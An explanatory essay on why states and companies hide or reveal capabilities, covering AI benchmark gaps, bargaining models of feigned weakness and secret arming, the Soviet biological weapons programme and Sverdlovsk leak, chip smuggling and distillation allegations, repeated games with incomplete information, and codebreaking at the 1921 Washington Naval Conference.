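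In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in its strongest setting scored 58 on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. Xiaomi reported 46.3 on the same index for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which put it ahead of the other leading Chinese open models.

The amount of time that a gap in points represents depends on the rate of progress. The frontier score on Epoch's index has recently risen by about 14 points a year, so a rival eight points behind is about seven months behind. If progress slowed to seven points a year, the same gap would mean about 14 months. An official could then announce that the lead had doubled, even though the difference between the models had not changed.

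These measurements also cover only models that outsiders can test. OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, and Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too. The scores also don't show how many chips or how much money a company used, which it may have reasons to hide. The published gap is therefore evidence about the real one, but a government that treats it as exact repeats a version of the mistake of 1958, when an estimate of a rival's capability was confused with what the rival had.

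Even an accurate score can mislead. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that people can solve without instructions. On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The difference came from the harness, the software that passes each game to the model and keeps track of what has happened. The lower score used the foundation's standard harness, which works the same way for every company's model. The higher score used a harness with features OpenAI designed to help its model manage long records of earlier moves.

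Someone comparing models should use the 62.7% score. The best earlier result was 30.2%, which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored in July, so Astra roughly doubled it. Comparing 99.9% with that result would make it look as if Astra had more than tripled it. But a government that wants to know what Americans can do with Astra in practice may learn more from the 99.9% score, because OpenAI's customers can use its tools as well. OpenAI said that Astra "saturates" the test, which is true of the higher score. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra had reached human-level general intelligence.

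Because the foundation published both scores, readers could see how much the harness mattered. If OpenAI alone had known both scores, it could have released only the higher one without saying anything false. A careful reader would ask for the result on the standard harness and treat a refusal as a bad sign, since a company with a good result would want to show it. This inference is weaker between rival governments. As with silence about weapons, a state may withhold a score because it is poor or because it is so good that publishing it would alarm the other side.

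## Hiding a capability or a breach of an agreement

A government that withholds a good test score gives up whatever it might have gained in talks by revealing the score, but it may still have reasons to withhold it. A rival that underestimates the government may slow down or prepare badly for a war, and a weapon that nobody knows about cannot provoke sanctions or an attack. If the government has promised not to build the weapon, revealing it would also prove that the government broke its promise.

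### Looking weak on purpose

In most bargaining models, a strong state tries to prove its strength to get better terms. Slantchev (2009), in *Feigning Weakness*, showed why it may instead pretend to be weak. If the talks fail and war follows, it will do better against an opponent that thought it was weak and did not prepare.

In his model, the state with private information, B, demands a share of a prize worth 1. If the other state, A, refuses, it can mobilise extra forces before the war that follows. Suppose mobilising subtracts 0.1 from A's payoff, war subtracts 0.05 from each side's, and B is equally likely to be strong or weak.

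| B's chance of winning | B is weak | B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| If A does not mobilise | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| If A mobilises | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Mobilising improves A's chances by 0.3 against a strong B but by only 0.05 against a weak one. It is worth doing only if A thinks B is more than 20% likely to be strong.

In one equilibrium, B demands either 0.75 or 0.51. Only a strong B makes the large demand, so A refuses it 86% of the time and mobilises whenever it refuses. A refuses the small demand only 20% of the time and does not mobilise. For a strong B, war is worth 0.55 against a prepared opponent and 0.85 against an unprepared one. A strong B therefore gets about 0.58 on average from either demand, and it makes the small one a quarter of the time. One small demand in five comes from a strong B, which is just too few to make A mobilise.

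Slantchev also found that a strong state feigns weakness less often when it gains more from catching its opponent unprepared. If B's chance of beating an unprepared A rose from 0.90 to 0.95, A would mobilise whenever it thought B was more than 17% likely to be strong, and a strong B could make the small demand only 20% of the time without prompting A to mobilise. A strong B feigns weakness more often when mobilising is expensive for A.

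His main case is the Korean War. China could have backed Zhou Enlai's warning of October 1950 by massing troops openly, but it sent its armies into North Korea in secret and hid every man and animal by day. In late November the American command estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese were facing over 440,000 United Nations troops, and General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive to end the war by Christmas. China had more than 300,000 soldiers there, who defeated the offensive.

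Washington had taken the lack of visible preparations as evidence that China was bluffing. In Slantchev's model this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a strong state may also avoid sending a costly signal. Open mobilisation would have made China's threat more credible, but it would also have exposed Chinese troops to American bombers. This explanation assumes China preferred deterring the Americans to fighting them. Some historians think its leaders wanted the war, which would explain the secrecy, but Slantchev rejects that view.

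### Why states arm in secret

Slantchev's B begins with private information. Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori asked in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (2008) where such information comes from. In their models, neither side starts with private information. Each side decides how much to arm before they bargain and has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about that decision, even though the uncertainty creates a risk of war.

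The mechanism appears in the report's first worked example if B can become strong by spending 0.1 on weapons that A cannot see. Fighting is still worth 0.5 to a strong B and 0.2 to a weak one, and A offers one of those two amounts. If A were sure that B had armed, it would offer 0.5, and B would do better to stay unarmed and accept. If A were sure that B had not armed, it would offer 0.2, and B would do better to arm and fight, which would leave it with 0.4 after paying for the weapons.

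Neither certainty can last, so in equilibrium B arms 60% of the time and A makes the higher offer two-thirds of the time. War breaks out whenever an armed B receives the low offer, which happens 20% of the time. If A could see the weapons, B would always arm, A would always offer 0.5, and there would be no war. B would average 0.4, the same as with hidden weapons, so it gains nothing from secrecy here. But B cannot make A certain about weapons that A cannot see.

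The possibility of secret arming can also provoke an attack on a state that has not armed. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2013) found that when rivals can see a military investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the investment and peace prevails. When rivals may miss the investment, a state is tempted to present them with a finished weapon. Because the rivals know this, they may attack without conclusive evidence.

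### When to reveal a weapon

A state that reveals a capability may deter a rival or win concessions, but the rival can then look for a way to counter it. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* satirises the mistake of keeping a deterrent secret. The Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine to deter attack but has not yet announced it when an American bomber sets out.

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long examined the trade-off between concealing and revealing a secret capability in long peacetime rivalries. They concluded that states are more likely to reveal a capability if they can duplicate it and if the rival may be unable to counter it.

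Some invented figures show why both conditions matter. Suppose a secret weapon would be worth 50 in a war, the chance of war is 10%, and a rival that learned of the weapon could remove 60% of its value. The expected loss from revealing it is 50 × 0.1 × 0.6 = 3, so the state should reveal it only if the deterrence and concessions gained are worth more than 3. The expected loss would fall to 1.5 if another weapon could make up half of it, or to 0.5 if the rival could instead remove only 10% of the first weapon's value.

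A state can also reveal part of a capability. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that this may lead a rival to spend money on countermeasures against something it only partly understands. Former officials claimed a similar effect for the American missile-defence deception of the 1980s. Both approaches carry the risk that a rival that misunderstands the weapon will copy it instead of defending against it.

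### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up its offensive biological weapons. Britain had proposed a treaty to ban such weapons everywhere, and its draft also prohibited research and provided for on-site inspections. American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The Biological Weapons Convention of 10 April 1972 prohibited countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it gave them no way to check that others were complying. A country could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

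According to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme violated the convention from March 1975, when the treaty entered into force.

The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons work behind Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) explains that the country already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines, food supplements and protein. This gave Biopreparat a plausible purpose, while it secretly reported to a directorate of the defence ministry. The government classified the programme more highly than its nuclear weapons, because treaties did not forbid it to have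 those.

Leitenberg counted 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities in the programme, including those run by ministries. At least seven or eight production plants could together have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* that the Soviet Union had already stockpiled hundreds of tons of anthrax. Insiders and historians agree that the programme was very large, but they had little access to military records, so figures for its stocks are less certain than the existence of its factories.

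According to Zilinskas, secrecy meant that the Soviet Union's enemies would have had no defences ready if it had used biological weapons in a war, but it also meant that the weapons could not deter them. Once Moscow had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, it could no longer openly use biological weapons as a deterrent. It could still lawfully possess chemical weapons, and Zilinskas reports that it misled American officials into thinking its chemical weapons capability was greater than it was.

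### The anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, began dying of anthrax. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, workers at a military laboratory called Compound 19 had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent, and the machines ran for several hours without a replacement. Soviet reports listed 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the true figures are unknown because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records.

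Soviet officials blamed the anthrax outbreak on contaminated meat. The lie was plausible because anthrax does infect livestock, and people can catch it by eating or handling infected animals. Soviet doctors later attributed the outbreak to one 29-ton batch of animal feed, made at a plant about 15 kilometres from the centre of the city and bought by people who kept their own animals. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who studied the case for years, at first found the Soviet explanation plausible.

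Autopsy evidence contradicted the infected-meat explanation. Anthrax from infected meat attacks the gut, while inhaled spores attack the chest. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, had kept tissue samples and notes from autopsies on 42 victims. Meselson's *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* reported that this material showed the victims had inhaled the spores.

*The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) mapped where the victims had been. Most had worked or lived in a narrow zone that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died further along the same line, which matched the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak. The paper concluded that the spores had escaped from the laboratory.

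American intelligence agencies had therefore been right about the source, but their estimate of about 10 kilograms of spores was probably far too high. Meselson and his colleagues calculated that less than a gram could have caused the outbreak. The accident showed that the Soviet government had lied about what happened at Compound 19. It did not by itself prove that the facility was making weapons, since the convention allows some work with anthrax for defence.

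### Defectors and visits

The lie lasted until people who had worked in the programme began to talk. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989, in late October according to Leitenberg and in March according to Zilinskas. He described the programme to British and American officials, and in March 1990 the two governments asked Moscow to end it.

By Leitenberg's account, American and British leaders and officials raised the matter with Mikhail Gorbachev or his foreign minister as many as 15 times over the next 16 months. Gorbachev repeatedly denied that the programme existed, although Soviet documents show that he knew about it. Soviet military officials habitually lied to him too, so what he knew may have been incomplete. Internal documents show that Soviet leaders debated how to continue the cover-up, according to History News Network's *Cracking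 open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010).

In January 1991 American and British specialists visited four Biopreparat sites. At Vector, in Siberia, a staff member told them that the institute worked on smallpox, but more senior staff then denied it. Soviet officials visited American sites that December. Alibek later wrote that until that visit he had believed the United States still had an offensive programme. He left for the United States in 1992.

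President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had run an offensive biological weapons programme, and promised to end what remained of it. That September, Russia, Britain and the United States signed a statement that committed Russia to opening its military biological facilities. Talks on access from 1993 to 1996 failed. Western aid programmes gave outsiders access to former civilian sites, but the three main military sites remained closed. According to Zilinskas, Russian officials later returned to claiming that the Soviet work had been purely defensive.

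Western governments had suspected a breach for years but could not establish the programme's scale until insiders described it. The case probably makes concealment look less successful than it usually is, because historians can study only the programmes that someone has discovered.

### Whether American deception encouraged the programme

The United States may have helped persuade Soviet leaders that it was cheating too. From 1965, according to Leitenberg, the FBI and the US Army ran an operation to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme.

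*Polyakov's Run* (2000), by Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, connects this operation with the growth of the Soviet programme. Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans, passed on the false claim. Soviet leaders had good reason to trust it more than Nixon's announcement, because Nixon wanted them to believe him, while the claim appeared to be a stolen secret that the Americans wanted to hide.

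The timing makes Garthoff's suggestion possible. Zilinskas places the decision to expand the programme between 1969 and 1971, and the false messages arrived during those years. Soviet weapons scientists interviewed by Zilinskas and Leitenberg also recalled KGB briefings about a continuing American programme. But Soviet intelligence had often exaggerated American strength, so it might have given those briefings even without the FBI's false messages.

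Other evidence suggests that the false messages were not essential. The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since the 1920s. Garthoff also found a reference to a secret Soviet decree of August 1967 that called for preparations to match the American programme, which still existed then, but he could not obtain the decree. Soviet biologists also had their own motives. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading scientist with access to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money to catch up with Western genetics. Zilinskas thinks he promoted the military uses of genetics because that was the surest way to get the money.

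Leitenberg reports that the White House and the CIA learned of the operation in early 1971 and that it ended by the middle of that year. The American messages do not appear in the Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 that researchers have obtained. We can infer little from this about the original decision, because those papers were written at least 15 years later and the earlier records remain closed.

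The evidence that the United States sent the false messages is strong, but nobody has shown that they changed a Soviet decision. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* reports that a book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation a "horrendous mistake" and concluded that it may have reinforced a belief Soviet officials already held. Even that would have been harmful, because the messages undermined a true signal that the United States was disarming, one that had required a real sacrifice.

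### What an AI developer could hide

Biopreparat could hide behind civilian work because the same equipment can make both vaccines and weapons. Similarly, the chips that run a chatbot can also train a military system. Outsiders can estimate some parts of an AI programme better than others.

| What a developer could hide | What outsiders can use to estimate it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
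| Number of chips | Chip sales and the power use of large data centres | Who uses the chips, and for what |
| Origin of chips | Disassembled products, trade data and court records | Whether the known cases are typical |
| Training cost | The size of a published model and the stated amount of training data | Failed experiments, salaries and the price paid for chips |
| Models in internal use | Announcements, leaks and later releases | What the best unreleased model can do |
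| Copying from a rival's model | The rival's records and similarities between the models | Who sent the requests, and how much they helped |

Companies sometimes reveal part of what an unreleased model can do. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release a model that capable at mathematics for several months. Rivals learned from the announcement what was possible, but not how to do it. Companies that need investors and recruits have reasons to publicise such results, but a military laboratory may have none.

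### DeepSeek's costs and chips

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its V3 model in December 2024. Its technical report stated that training had taken 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800s, which came to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. Many commentators treated that as the full cost of competing with American laboratories, although DeepSeek had written in the report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of its market value on 27 January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3.

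Outsiders can check whether the published figure is plausible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active parameter and each token, or fragment of text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters at a time, which anyone can confirm from its published files, and DeepSeek says it trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens. These figures imply about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The main training run took 2.66 million of the reported chip-hours, so each chip would have performed about 340 trillion operations a second. That is roughly a third of its rated maximum at 16-bit precision, which is a normal level of efficiency. But outsiders cannot confirm the number of tokens from the files, and training on twice as many would have taken about twice the computing time.

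The files also do not show how many other chips the company had. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation. These included about 10,000 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023, and 10,000 H100s, which it could not legally sell there. SemiAnalysis estimated that the servers cost about $1.6 billion but did not document the purchases.

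Both figures could be right, because DeepSeek reported using 2,048 chips for a single run, while SemiAnalysis estimated all the chips the two companies could use. If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the run would have drawn about 3 megawatts and the larger stock about 75 megawatts. Power records could help distinguish those totals, but they would not show whether the chips were H800s or H100s.

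In June 2025 an American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large numbers of H100s despite the export controls. Nvidia replied that its review indicated DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. That September, in material published with an article in *Nature*, DeepSeek acknowledged that it also owned A100s, an older chip, and had used them in preparatory work. This admission did not prove a breach, because High-Flyer had bought thousands of A100s before Washington restricted them in 2022.

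An American official also told Reuters in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained a new model on Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips, but did not explain how the government knew. DeepSeek itself has said that it used H800s and A100s, while its use of H100s and Blackwells remains an allegation. A company that had broken the rules would have reason to deny it, and officials who want stricter rules have reason to emphasise breaches, so neither side's statements are conclusive.

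### Smuggled chips and Huawei's disclosures

Court cases provide better evidence that smuggling takes place. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, some of which never left the country. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is roughly 5,000 chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro over an alleged scheme involving about $2.5 billion of servers.

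Estimates of total smuggling are much higher than the proven cases. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know little about the trade. Prosecutors find only some of the smuggling, but researchers who rely on traders' claims may count the same chips twice or believe sellers' boasts.

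Trade data can mislead too. Singapore accounted for about 18% of Nvidia's revenue in its 2025 financial year, which led some observers to suspect that chips were passing through it to China. But Nvidia reported that shipments to Singapore made up less than 2% of its sales by value. Many companies were billed there for chips shipped elsewhere. Some chips may still have been diverted. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with lying to suppliers about where servers would end up, but the charges did not establish that the servers had reached China.

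Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, has sometimes hidden its progress and sometimes advertised it. In August 2023 it began selling a phone, the Mate 60 Pro, without announcing what processor it contained. The analysis firm TechInsights took one apart and found a chip made by the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, using a more advanced process than many American officials thought SMIC could use for mass production. By keeping the chip secret until the phone was on sale, Huawei gave the US government less time to interfere.

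In June 2025, while American and Chinese negotiators were meeting in London, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told the *People's Daily* that the United States exaggerated Huawei's achievements and that the company's chips were a generation behind. That month, an American export official estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025. Three months later, Huawei published a schedule for new AI chips up to 2028 and claimed that it could link thousands of them into one powerful system.

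Green and Long's conditions may explain the change. The United States had already restricted most of what Huawei needed, so disclosure exposed it to fewer new countermeasures, and Chinese customers needed to know what they could buy instead of Nvidia's chips. Ren's modesty and the later confidence both suited the company. Outsiders can test a chip once it is on sale, but they can't verify a schedule for 2028 until then.

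Disassembly also showed that some of Huawei's apparent manufacturing success depended on foreign components. In 2024 TechInsights found a component made by the Taiwanese company TSMC in one of Huawei's AI processors, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. TSMC stopped deliveries to a customer, Sophgo, which denied any dealings with Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, later cited unnamed government sources who said Huawei had obtained more than two million such components, a figure that TechInsights' finding does not confirm. If the sources are right, counting Huawei's finished processors would overstate how many chips China could make by itself.

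### Copying a model through its answers

A developer can also save time by asking a rival's model many questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models, but American developers generally forbid customers from using their services to build competing models.

In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still distilling American models. Later that month Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In April the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Chinese entities of running industrial-scale distillation campaigns.

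The Chinese embassy in Washington called such accusations groundless and said China valued protecting intellectual property. DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the charge in its *Nature* material. It said it had not deliberately trained V3 on OpenAI's answers, but the web pages it collected contained many of them, so the model might have learned from them indirectly.

Outsiders cannot easily check these claims, because Anthropic published totals and described how it had traced the accounts but did not release the records. The exchanges may well have taken place, since Anthropic could see the traffic, but identifying who was behind an account requires more inference. Anthropic already supported controls on chips, and it argued that the campaigns strengthened the case for them.

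Published models provide only weak evidence of how they were trained. Early users found that V3 sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT. A model trained deliberately on ChatGPT's answers might do that, but so might one trained on web pages full of them. If the mistake is equally likely in both cases, it should not change an observer's estimate of whether the training was deliberate.

If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would amount to 300 million tokens, or about 0.002% of the text it used to train V3, which is too little to have replaced that training. But DeepSeek used only about 800,000 examples in a later stage that taught R1 how to respond, so 150,000 good answers obtained through distillation could matter a great deal there. The number of exchanges alone is not enough to tell whether the company used them this way, or how much its models improved if it did.

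## Using secret knowledge of the other side's position

A government that cannot trust what its rival says may spy on it instead. In the first worked example, A thought B was 40% likely to be strong. A's best offer was worth 0.6 to A on average but led to war 40% of the time. If a spy reported B's type, A would offer 0.2 to a weak B and 0.5 to a strong one. That would raise A's average to 0.68 and remove the risk of war, and B would do no worse.

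Secret knowledge is harder to use when the two sides will meet again. If A's offers always match the least that B will accept, B may work out that A has a spy and close the leak. Hart (1982), in *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, illustrated the problem with an investor who knows that a small company has developed a very profitable product. Buying a large number of shares would alert everyone else and push up the price, while buying only a few would earn very little. The other investors can't be sure that heavy buying means good news, because someone might buy heavily just to mislead them.

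### Research for the arms control agency

Game theorists first studied this problem for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns worked on it between 1965 and 1968 under the agency's contract with Mathematica, a consulting firm in Princeton. American and Soviet negotiators were meeting repeatedly in Geneva, and neither side knew how many weapons the other had. The Soviets might learn something about the American arsenal from anything the Americans proposed, which would affect the next round of talks. According to the publisher's summary of Aumann (1995), *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information, vol 1*, neither side could tell what a given agreement would be worth to it, because that depended on the other side's weapons and ability to make more.

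The three men reported their results to the agency, but their reports were not published until that book appeared in 1995. The reports had already started a field of research by 1978, yet the mathematician Sylvain Sorin recalled in a review of the book (Sorin, *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*) that he could read three of them that year only because a colleague gave him copies.

Their basic model has two players and two payoff tables, a and b. Chance picks table a with probability p and table b otherwise. Both players know p, but only the first learns which table was picked. They then play that table over and over. In each round, the first player chooses a row, the second chooses a column, and the second pays the first the number where the row and column meet. The game is therefore zero-sum, since one player's gain is the other's loss. Both players see the choices but not the payments,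 so the second can learn which table is in use only by watching what the first chooses. Both care about their average payoff over a very long series of rounds.

The informed player could ignore its secret and choose its rows the same way whichever table was real. The second player would then learn nothing, and the two would in effect be playing an average of the tables, weighted by p. u(p) is the most the informed player can guarantee itself per round in that average game.

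Aumann and Maschler proved that the long-run value of the full game is the smallest concave function that lies on or above u. A function is concave if its graph never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. The smallest such function looks like a string pulled tight over the graph of u. The informed player should reveal nothing where the string touches the graph. Where the string runs above it, the informed player gains by revealing some information, which should move the other player's belief to the nearest point of contact on one side or the other.

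### When to reveal nothing

Renault (2008), in a survey also called *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, uses three pairs of tables to show how much the best strategy can vary. One pair could describe a smuggler who sends a shipment of chips to one of two ports each week. A buyer is waiting at only one port, which is port A in table a and port B in table b. The inspectors don't know which port has the buyer. They search one port a week and later learn where the shipment went, but not whether anyone collected it.

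| | Table a: search port B | Table a: search port A | Table b: search port B | Table b: search port A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship to port A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ship to port B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the smuggler ignores what it knows, its average payoff is u(p) = p(1 − p). At p = 1/2 it picks a port at random, finds a buyer there half the time and avoids the inspectors half the time, so it earns 1/4 a week on average. If it always ships to the buyer's port, it earns 1/2 on average in the first week, while the inspectors are still guessing. After that, the inspectors search that port every week and the smuggler earns nothing.

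The graph of p(1 − p) is an arch, which is already concave, so in the long run the smuggler can do no better than ignore its secret. Over ten weeks it would earn 2.5 by ignoring the secret and only 0.5 by using it from the start. It would earn slightly more, 2.75, by ignoring the secret for nine weeks and using it in the tenth, when what the inspectors learned would no longer matter.

### When to reveal everything

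Another of Renault's pairs reverses the signs. A chip company can store its stock in either of two warehouses and has discovered that one has a faulty lock. A thief who doesn't know which lock is faulty tries one warehouse each night.

| | Table a: thief tries A | Table a: thief tries B | Table b: thief tries A | Table b: thief tries B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store in A | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Store in B | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

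In table a the faulty lock is at warehouse B, so the company should always use A. The thief will soon work out why, but cannot profit because the lock at A is sound. The company therefore loses nothing by revealing its secret. If it hid the secret by using both warehouses, it would lose p(1 − p) a night on average, or 1/4 at p = 1/2. The graph of u now dips below zero between its two ends, and the string runs straight across at zero, touching the graph only at those ends, where the thief is certain which lock is faulty.

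### When to reveal part of a secret

In the third pair, the second player has three columns to choose from.

| | Table a: column 1 | Table a: column 2 | Table a: column 3 | Table b: column 1 | Table b: column 2 | Table b: column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

If the second player knows that table a is real, it can choose column 2 and pay nothing. If it knows that b is real, it can choose column 1 and pay nothing. If it doesn't know which table is real, it can choose column 3, where it pays 2 if the informed player's row suits the real table and receives 2 if it does not. At p = 1/2, an informed player who ignores its secret has the right row half the time, so the second player breaks even on average with column 3. The informed player therefore earns zero whether it reveals everything or nothing.

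The informed player can earn 1 by revealing part of what it knows. Before the first round, it picks a row at random, with odds that depend on the real table, and then plays that row in every round.

| | Picks the top row | Picks the bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| If table a is real | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| If table b is real | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Second player's belief in table a afterwards | 3/4 | 1/4 |

When the second player sees the top row, Bayes' rule raises its belief in table a from 1/2 to 3/4. At that belief it loses 4 × 1/4 = 1 on average with column 2, 2 × 3/4 − 2 × 1/4 = 1 with column 3, and 3 with column 1. Column 3 no longer averages zero, as it did at a belief of 1/2, and column 2 still loses 4 if the table is b. The bottom row has the same effect in reverse, lowering the belief to 1/4. Since u is 1 at both 1/4 and 3/4, the informed player averages 1. To keep the other side unsure, it must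 play the wrong row for ever with probability 1/4.

The same method can produce other beliefs. Suppose the second player initially believes that table a is real with probability p, and the informed player wants a signal that appears with overall probability λ to change that belief to r. The informed player then sends the signal with probability λr/p when a is real and λ(1 − r)/(1 − p) when b is. With λ = 1/2, r = 3/4 and p = 1/2, these probabilities are 3/4 and 1/4, as in the table. The only restriction is that the second player's possible later beliefs, weighted by how often they occur, must average to p.

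### Why a long series limits the gain

No strategy can earn the informed player more than the height of the string in the long run, because Renault's proof limits how much the second player's belief can change per round on average. Starting from p = 1/2, its belief in table a moves by at most 5 percentage points a round on average over 100 rounds, and by at most half a percentage point over 10,000. In most rounds of a long game, the informed player must therefore act almost as if it had no secret, and it earns little more than u at the second player's current belief.

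The side with secret knowledge can earn more per round in a short game. Sorin notes that the value per round of a game with n rounds exceeds the long-run value by at most C/√n, where C is a constant that depends on the payoff tables. Making the game four times as long halves this maximum gain. The smuggler's first week is an extreme case, since a single round is worth 1/2 to the smuggler while the long-run average is 1/4.

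The uninformed player can keep the informed player from getting more than the long-run value, even without knowing the informed player's strategy. To do this, it must know the two possible payoff tables and that the other player may know which one is real. A government that has never considered that someone might be reading its telegrams is therefore much easier to exploit.

### When both sides can gain

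Arms talks are not zero-sum, because both governments lose from a war or an expensive arms race. A government with a secret may therefore want to share some of it. Sorin points out that cooperation can fail in such games even when it would benefit both players, because neither can rule out being cheated.

Hart (1985) described every equilibrium of the repeated game in which one player has a secret and the players' interests may partly agree. In each, the players communicate until they reach a settled plan, with punishments for a player caught departing from it. They communicate either through moves by the informed player that reveal part of its secret or through a lottery that neither player can rig. This communication can take place in several stages, whereas the cheap talk in Crawford and Sobel's model consisted of a single message.

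An example with invented numbers shows why a lottery might help. A loose inspection agreement is worth 4 to a government and a strict one is worth 2, whether or not the government intends to cheat. Having no agreement is worth nothing to either side. The government's rival gains 3 from a loose agreement if the government is honest, loses heavily if it cheats, and gains 1 from a strict agreement in either case. If claiming to be honest always won the loose agreement, a cheat would make the claim too. But if the claim led to an even chance of a loose agreement or none, it would be worth 2 on average, the same as accepting the strict one. A cheat would then have no reason to lie, and the rival would average 1.5 with an honest government, instead of the 1 it would get from a strict agreement.

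To hold the lottery, each side picks one of two moves at random, at the same moment. They sign the loose agreement if the moves match and nothing if the moves differ. As long as one side chooses at random, the other cannot change the odds.

The plan can break down if the lottery produces no agreement, because the rival then believes its partner is honest and both would rather sign the loose agreement after all. A cheat who expected this would lie. In Hart's equilibria, neither player can gain by departing from the plan alone, but the two can still abandon it together. His theorem also describes the many possible equilibria without predicting which one two governments would reach, and some may require a very long exchange of signals and lotteries.

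### Tokyo's instructions in 1921

The best-known case of a negotiator reading the other side's instructions comes from the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22, where the main naval powers met to stop a race in capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). Charles Evans Hughes, the US secretary of state, surprised the delegates in his opening speech by proposing that the United States scrap 30 ships, Britain 23 and Japan 25, and that all three stop building for ten years. This would leave their fleets in a ratio of 10:10:6, but Japan wanted 10:7 with the United States.

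Hughes was receiving Japan's diplomatic telegrams from the Cipher Bureau, a New York codebreaking office that Herbert Yardley ran for the State Department and the army. Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, reconstructed what the bureau sent him. The bureau had been reading Japanese cables since early 1920, and during the conference its translations reached Hughes one day to two weeks after the originals.

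On 28 November the bureau intercepted the most valuable cable, in which Tokyo told its delegates to avoid a clash with the United States and Britain and listed the positions they could take, in order of preference.

| Position | Ratio to the US fleet | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10:7 | None listed |
| Second | 10:6.5 | None listed |
| Third | 10:6 | Japan keeps its new battleship *Mutsu* and gives up the older *Settsu*; the powers reduce or freeze their Pacific fortifications |
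| Fourth, to be avoided if possible | 10:6 | Hughes's original terms |

Four days later the head of the Japanese delegation, Baron Kato, told Hughes that Japan's security required 10:7 and that his government and parliament supported this. The cables gave Hughes good reason to doubt that Tokyo would insist. He could also discount the demands for 10:7 in the Japanese press. Public anger can limit what a government is able to concede, but Tokyo had helped to produce this anger. In early December it told its delegates that it had "guided certain suitable Japanese newspapers" to support them.

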